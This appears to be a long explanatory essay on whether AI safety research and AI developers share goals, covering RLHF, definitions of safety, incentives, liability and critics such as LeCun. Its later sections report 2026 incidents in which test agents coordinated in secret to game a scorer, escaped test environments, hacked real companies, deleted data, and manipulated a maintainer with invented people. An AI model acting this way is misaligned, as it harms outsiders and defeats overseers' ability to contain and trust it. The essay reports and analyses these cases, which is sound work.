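# Do AI safety research and the wider AI community want the same things?

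## What "AI safety research" and "the broader AI community" mean

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. It began with a few philosophers and computer scientists and is now an ordinary part of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. AI companies, universities, non-profits and governments all employ safety researchers. People disagree about whether these researchers want the same things as the rest of the AI community. The disagreement is hard to follow because "safety" has one broad meaning and several narrow ones, and "the AI community" includes groups that want different things.

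### Safety, capabilities, alignment and ethics

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things better or more cheaply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers work on making AI trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" leaves room for work that does both.

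Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. David Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, calls the first goal intent alignment and the second value alignment. Intent alignment is enough for a translation app, which only has to translate on request. But an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may have to guess what a person would want next. If its values differ slightly from that person's, its mistakes could be hard to undo. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that the values in question may be those of a developer, a user, a community or a whole society. A model that helps a fraudster write scam emails is aligned with its user but unsafe for everyone else. Krueger also complains that researchers who call a model aligned mostly mean that it seems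 aligned to them. Proving that it is aligned is a separate and possibly harder problem, which he calls assurance.

AI ethics research covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the effects AI already has on society. It has its own conferences and grew out of studies that documented discrimination by systems in use in face analysis, health care and web search.

### How RLHF works

Most people who use a chatbot have met one product of alignment research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only this training. Krueger recalls that it would translate "apple" into French if the user typed a list of fruits with their French names and left the last one blank, but that it did not follow instructions. RLHF supplies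 what was missing:

1. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
3. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any given answer.
4. The first model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well.

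The method works because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, people find it easier to judge a complicated piece of writing than to produce a good one. It can also be cheap. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) estimate that 5,000 human judgements in their experiments took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3. The resulting model, InstructGPT, differed from GPT-3 only in this extra training, but raters found its answers more appropriate and more faithful to explicit instructions. Krueger credits alignment techniques with turning GPT-3 into a product that anyone could use. The weakness of RLHF is that it trains models to win approval, and people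 sometimes approve of flattery or confident mistakes.

### How the field arose

Worries over intelligent machines are about as old as computing. *Alignment*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Moore and Gottlieb, quotes Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage. For half a century few computer scientists worked on the problem. The groups that took it up in the 2000s, chiefly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at any intellectual task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject, that such a machine could destroy humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. This danger is the main example of an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss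 of humanity's prospects.

Some of the people who shared this worry founded companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century in 2011, and when Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a part of the deal. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, promising AI that would benefit all of humanity, partly because they feared that Google would otherwise have the technology to itself. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They reasoned that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and that people who take the risks seriously should be among those building them. Founders have mixed motives and tend to present them favorably in public. Still, concern about AI was a reason for building it at all three companies, which helps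 explain why so many safety researchers and AI developers share an employer.

Meanwhile, safety researchers were trying to win over other machine learning researchers. Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by widening it to include problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

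"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets superintelligence aside. Amodei and colleagues argued that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They defined an accident as a case where designers had one task in mind but the system they built did something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five research problems with an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from infrequent guidance to treat a stray phone differently from a stray candy wrapper (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it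 learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). A reader could care about all five problems without believing in superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues expected progress on them to make AI more useful.

AI safety research took time to gain acceptance. In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* still described it as an emerging field that had workshops at the big machine-learning conferences but no conference of its own. Language models then made alignment a practical concern. In *Whose Safety?*, a critical study of the field's priorities, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety accounted for 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

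AI safety gained public attention in 2023. In March an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the profession had once ignored this risk, but the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so both people who wanted to slow AI down and people who were racing to build it could sign.

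### The dispute over what counts as safety

*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) describes a November 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke of threats to humanity as a whole and also to individuals, communities and institutions. The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* uses a very different standard for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Under that standard, a system is safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. The scope of AI safety can change even within a single series of publications. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues dropped all four in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

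The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort the competing definitions of AI safety research into three kinds. Under what they call the Safety Conception, it is any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which includes work on bias and privacy as well as bioterrorism. This definition would still exclude a study of how AI might improve political representation, because such a study is not about reducing harm. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophes, mainly from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. It excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, and proposals to license AI developers.

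They defend the Safety Conception on two grounds. The first is that it explains why existing research belongs together, since most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models, and small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. The second, practical ground is that a field that defines itself by catastrophe will automatically rank other harms lower, keep the experts on those harms out of policy discussions, and make it easier for companies to talk about safety while resisting regulation. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

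Someone who fears extinction may object that this would leave work on catastrophe with too little support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that such work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still be supported if it reduced harm more than other work did. That is fair, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will also disagree about which work does the most good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves suspect that it will not be work on catastrophe.

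The choice of definition affects whether safety research and the wider AI community appear to conflict. Suppose an engineer stops a customer-service chatbot from leaking home addresses. Under the Safety Conception, this is safety work of the kind every competent product team does, so safety and product development have little to disagree about. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it isn't safety work, and the engineer may know safety researchers mainly as people who delay her release. Similarly, an expert on biased hiring software is one of the, safety researchers under the first definition but competes with them for grants under the second.

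Silva deliberately defined safety research narrowly, centring it on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, but most of the papers counted were on less exotic topics. Of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The true share of work on these last topics is probably higher, because the count covers only conference papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that recent safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts.

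### Who belongs to the AI community

Academic machine-learning researchers mostly work on topics other than safety and ethics. In Silva's count, about nine in ten papers were about neither. Surveys have asked these researchers for their opinions of AI, but in their work, they need new results and the freedom to publish them.

Engineers and product teams are responsible for whether a product works, sells and ships on time, which gives them their own reasons to care about safety. Casper and Mindermann describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. Company leaders set budgets and approve releases while investors and competitors watch, and they may see the same safety test as a protection one month and a delay the next.

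Open-weight developers value access and publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Many safeguards depend on a company monitoring how people use its model, and these don't work once the model is running on someone else's computer. Ethics researchers are also part of the AI community, although they and safety researchers mostly work separately and, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, compete for attention and funding. Ordinary users and the general public belong to none of these groups, and what is good for a company's customers may not be good for everyone else.

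Safety researchers work at several of the same institutions. Contributors to the Singapore agenda came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei; universities such as Oxford, Berkeley and Tsinghua; non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI; and government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The list comes from one meeting, so it doesn't show what share of safety researchers work at each kind of institution. Researchers also move between institutions. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were at Google Brain when they wrote about the cleaning robot, and five years later they helped found Anthropic. A safety researcher at a company and one at a government institute may agree on every technical question but disagree about how far to trust the company.

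### Three kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are about final aims. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. A researcher who works to keep humans in control wants a different future, and better engineering will not resolve that disagreement.

Conflicts over means and resources are more common. They concern the pace of development, the openness of research, and who gets computing power and money. An open-weight developer and a safety researcher may both want AI to benefit as many people as possible. The developer publishes a model so that scientists everywhere can study and adapt it. The safety researcher objects that nobody can recall it afterwards and users can remove its safeguards. Casper and Mindermann accept both points.

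Other conflicts are over a particular decision, such as a release date. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with added safeguards. An employee who shared all of their company's aims and approved of its general pace could still have argued for waiting until the test results were clearer.

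## The view that safety research and AI development share a goal

Many people who build AI, and many who work on making it safe, say that the two groups want the same thing. They are comparing the goals of safety researchers with the goals of AI companies and their paying customers. The basic argument is short:

1. An AI system that ignores instructions, fails unpredictably or harms customers is a bad product.
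2. Research on preventing these failures is safety research.
3. So developers need safety research, even if they care only about sales.

Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent has to follow the shop's refund policy, refuse a customer who types "ignore your rules and pay me double", and stop when the manager tells it to. Safety researchers would call these problems alignment, adversarial robustness (holding up against people who try to make a system fail) and control. The shopkeeper may not know these terms but would still refuse to buy an agent that failed at these tasks. The usual real example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and made chatbots something people would pay for.

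Company leaders make the same case. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that the wish to empower people and keep them in control justifies both building AI and limiting how far superintelligence outstrips them. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". In his view, careful companies can deliver the benefits and make the risks very small.

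His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the commercial case to WIRED in December 2025. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests, which may look alarming but can sell a buyer on the improved car. The comparison is a good one, but a crash test mostly measures what happens to the people inside the car, who chose it, and AI may also harm people who didn't choose to use it.

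OpenAI has held a version of this view for years. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called discussing safety and capabilities separately a "false dichotomy", because the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This definition makes getting AI's benefits to people part of safety, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted most of the argument. The definition will not persuade someone who thinks preventing a catastrophe may require having less AI.

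### What safety researchers publish

Step 2 is partly a claim about what safety researchers work on, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, checked it against the published literature. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as training, operation or deletion. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Tracing citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

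They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers. For example, an image classifier may work on clean photographs but fail on blurred ones, or it may learn from wrongly labelled examples. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes not knowing how a model reaches its answers. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which included work on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction, along with the few papers on existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while the rest concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity. About two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete fix.

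Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of work that made aircraft and medicines safer. They worry that treating existential risk as the whole of AI safety drives away engineers who would otherwise help, though they don't dismiss the risk itself.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method made some of this overlap likely. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so a search for it will find many papers on classification accuracy, although the check for a safety motive should have removed some of them. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, as they acknowledge, so it probably undercounts work on catastrophe. Still, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a newer count of conference papers, found far more work on interpretability (657 papers) than on scheming and deception (34), as Silva's count did.

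Published safety research largely covers the same topics as other AI research, but two people can work on the same topic for different reasons. One interpretability researcher may want to find out why a model misreads invoices, and another may want to catch a model that is deceiving its developers. The same paper can help both. However, once a company has fixed its invoice problem, it may see no reason to pay for the remaining research on deception.

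### Trust and adoption

Some customers avoid AI because they don't trust it, even though they have never had a bad experience with it. This gives developers a reason to care about safety beyond the faults in their own products. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) argues that a trusted system of AI development helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation while avoiding a backlash. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta took part, speaking for themselves and not for their employers.

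Song and colleagues also explained why rivals might work together on safety. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because neither loses much of an advantage by sharing it and a crash is bad for both. Song and colleagues call the AI equivalents "areas of mutual interest". These include methods for evaluating risks, standards for managing them, and agreed thresholds for when a risk is too high. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann add that a few well-publicized incidents anywhere can keep everyone from benefiting from a technology.

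Some commercial evidence supports this view. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, credited the company's focus on safety with helping it win large business customers. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that this focus reassures corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors'. Fortune also suggested that his constant talk of danger might be part of the problem. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% when it announced a safety delay on 30 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, one day's trading in a company that had listed 11 days earlier is weak evidence.

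When AI companies share the public's trust, an accident at one can frighten customers away from all of them, but the company responsible bears only part of the lost business. Each company therefore has a reason to want high safety standards across the industry, and also a reason to leave the expense of meeting them to the others.

### Can one careful company raise standards for the rest?

Dario Amodei's answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top", which he illustrates with hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, a careful company can reduce the risks from its rivals' models as well as its own.

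The best-documented test of this view is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy from September 2023 that committed the company to adding stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a dangerous weapon. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such plans (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and rivals under the same public pressure might have written their policies anyway.

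Other parts of the plan went less well. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

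In February 2026 Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy, separating what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. A critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI were more sympathetic. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody would keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

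Rivals can copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this harm outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, and that even the best safeguards are far from adequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Whether the strategy has reduced risk overall depends on how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, which neither side has measured.

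### Who pays for an accident

The basic argument assumes that a company suffers when its product does harm. The company often does suffer, but it rarely bears all of the harm. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

In a hypothetical case, a company has a new model ready to release. Delaying it for more safety work would cost the company $200 million and lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and other people $45 billion.

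| | Loss from an accident | Expected saving from the delay (1% of the loss) | Cost of the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $5 billion | $50 million | $200 million | Release now |
| Society, including the company | $50 billion | $500 million | $200 million | Wait |

A company can release a risky product without anyone there being careless or dishonest. Its managers may know the true risk, want the product to be safe, employ excellent safety researchers, and still decide to release it after calculating correctly.

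The company would agree to wait if its own loss exceeded $20 billion, because one percent of that loss would then be more than $200 million. It already stands to lose $5 billion, so the law could raise its loss above $20 billion by making it pay for a little over a third of the $45 billion in damage to others. If victims could win their cases only half the time, the law would have to charge it for over two-thirds of that damage.

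Whether the company and society agree also depends on how much the safety work reduces the risk. With the same losses, the company would delay release if the work lowered the chance of an accident by more than four percentage points, and society would delay for any reduction above 0.4 points. They disagree only between those two figures, and above four points the shared-goal argument holds. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, as Anthropic found with its biology tests, and a company under pressure to launch may settle on an estimate that favors release.

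The example simplifies the cost of delay. Some of the company's $200 million might be sales that go to a rival. Society doesn't lose that money, so its case for waiting may be stronger than the table suggests. But customers also lose the use of the product during the delay. If that loss came to more than $300 million, society would also be better off with an immediate release.

No court can make a company pay out more than it has, which limits what liability can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could compensate the victims of that, and if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue. Amodei rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety and wants regulation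 as well. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this, though they disagree about much else.

Competition makes waiting harder still. OpenAI says its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at "a real competitive cost". It therefore wants shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. This is a significant concession from a company that believes in the shared goal, because cautious companies would not need that protection if the market reliably rewarded caution.

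Real cases fit the pattern in the example. Casper and Mindermann report a large increase in the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. They describe the science of preventing this abuse as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are getting companies to adopt the available methods and making safeguards that users cannot remove. Some commercial providers lacked effective protections, so paying customers got the images they wanted and the people pictured were harmed. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

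Research spending shows signs of the same gap. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. They found that company research had shifted towards alignment and testing before release, and away from problems that appear in use, such as bias. They blame both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk, so the profit motive may not fully explain the shift.

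For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of research areas from a list of 105. Six of the ten approaches rated most promising involved testing for dangerous capabilities, which the institute considers underfunded relative to the risk. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon mainly protects people who will never be customers of the model's developer.

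### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has a different objection, which would apply even if companies paid for every accident. He argues that no technical advance in safety or alignment is good in itself, because people can misuse any such advance. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants will also help that user build a dangerous AI. Companies use better alignment almost immediately to ship products faster and build tools for their own developers. Researchers who want to know whether their work helps humanity therefore need what he calls a social model, an account of which people, businesses and governments will use the work, and for what.

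Critch objects to the belief that a researcher can pick a safe-sounding topic and stop thinking about companies and politics. He does not object to products as such. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the release helped the public understand what was coming. He also accepts that faster AI progress can sometimes be safer, for instance if waiting would let computing power build up that a later system could suddenly exploit. He adds that large alliances tend to blur words such as "safety", "alignment" and "security", because vague words let more people join. This is a reason to be less reassured by how many AI companies say they favor safety.

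One reply is that his conclusion depends on which danger is greater. Suppose an AI is more likely to cause a disaster by pursuing a goal nobody intended than by obeying the wrong person. Then research that makes AI obey its users does good on average, even if some users misuse the AI and the research speeds up AI development. This is a reasonable defense of much alignment work. But anyone who judges obedience to the wrong people to be the smaller danger must have some idea of who will give the orders, which is already a crude social model.

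Other researchers point to work that seems helpful almost regardless of who uses it, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and public demonstrations of how easily someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. This work gives decision-makers evidence they would otherwise lack, though it relies on them to act on it.

A more speculative reply is that future AI might work out human values for itself. If those values were much the same everywhere, it would matter less who built the system. The person who suggested this conceded that it requires strong assumptions, and that in general an alignment technique might have very different results in North Korea than in North America.

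One reply is that "safety research helps" may still be a good approximation, even if it has exceptions. It probably is for the refund agent, because the shop wants the agent to follow its policy, its customers mostly want the same, and an agent that can only issue refunds cannot do much damage. The approximation gets worse as agents become more capable and more people can use them. A training method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably will work for both a hospital and a gang of fraudsters, and its inventor can't tell which will gain more without knowing who has access to the agents and whether anyone monitors what they do.

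## The view that safety advocates obstruct AI research

Some AI researchers, investors and officials think that AI safety advocates hold back useful work. They compare the advocates' goals with those of the academic researchers, start-ups and open-weight developers whom new limits would affect. They make four charges: the feared risks are speculative, rules written to prevent them protect large companies, limits on open-weight models harm science and competition, and delay leads to deaths. Someone can accept one of these charges and reject the rest.

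### LeCun's case that the risks are speculative

Yann LeCun is the best-known of these critics. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push" and that company leaders who warn of extinction frighten the public for no good reason.

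LeCun told a Paris audience in September that large language models will not lead to humanlike intelligence, because they learn to predict the next word rather than how the physical world works (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*, 2026). In Seoul a month later, he said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces what people already know (Park Ji-eun, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026). He expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, which would give engineers time to fix faults. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets. If he is right, rules written to guard against superintelligence restrict today's systems because of a danger that only a different technology could pose.

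LeCun has a commercial interest in this argument, since AMI Labs is developing an alternative to language models, but that doesn't make him wrong. His exception for software is a more serious problem, because hospitals, banks and power grids run on software, and an agent that is good at nothing else could still do great damage. His comparison with jets also helps his opponents, because flying became safe partly through investigators studying every crash and regulators being able to ground planes, and many safety advocates want something similar for AI.

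Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives Dario Amodei's estimate as 10–25% and Hinton's as 10–20%, while LeCun says only that a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton and LeCun agree that these numbers are guesses. But the risk could still be large, and governments work to prevent nuclear war even though they can't measure its likelihood either.

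### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tasks from a test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, which had fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

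OpenAI let three outside researchers study what went wrong. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored their answers so that they could cheat.

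Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The scorer didn't check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

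LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them and escaped because OpenAI had built a leaky test environment. The first claim is wrong. The instructions allowed only one method of solving each task, and agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the other agents.

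The second half is largely right. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

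OpenAI also found causes in its own training. Over one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents became more likely to probe the systems around them and to send each other forbidden messages. Better security would have contained this behavior but not removed it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

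The outside investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, could remove confidential information, and agreed with the researchers that they would not cover whether its safeguards were adequate. The researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. Hjalmar Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' explanations.

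### The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases

Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

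In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures, because Claude had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with increasingly strong signs that the targets were real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden its actions or pursued a goal beyond its task, and it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four cases.

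Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not count this as misalignment, because the model stopped each time it realized that the systems were real. Anthropic's experience suggests caution about that reasoning, because one of its research models also stopped by itself but usually carried on when researchers replayed the case. Meta disclosed an incident too, but said it involved neither an escape from a test environment nor a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

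Britain's AI Security Institute found a case that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. In later replays, the institute told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might do harm and attacked anyway. When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time, and three other models attacked 0–13% of the time.

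These cases make it hard to call every loss-of-control risk speculative. Agents have knowingly gone beyond their instructions and harmed outsiders, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026. The cases do not show that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the *International AI Safety Report* concluded in 2026 that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. LeCun can still call extinction speculative, but the evidence no longer supports having "zero concerns" about rogue agents.

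### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt the predictions of superintelligence, but they take safety more seriously than LeCun does. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed the world, but people adopted them gradually and kept control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI and reject treating it as a separate species.

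Their policy is resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and repairing harm no matter which AI people use. For example, when a criminal asks a chatbot for a persuasive email, the chatbot can't tell whether he will use it to advertise a product or steal passwords. But the victim's email provider can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Improving the provider's filter protects people whichever chatbot wrote the email, even if its developer ignores the law.

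Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who may build or obtain powerful AI because it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if one of them fails. They worry less about what AI will do by itself than about what people will do with it, from terrorism and cyberwarfare to business practices that widen inequality. They also want more research on how criminals actually use AI.

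Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's thesis became popular in 2025 among people disappointed by GPT-5. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

The 2026 incidents changed some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published that September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had given too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still see the incidents as mainly a security failure, and say OpenAI neglected methods that would have prevented the attack. But they also say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and they want companies to pay for the harm their agents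 do.

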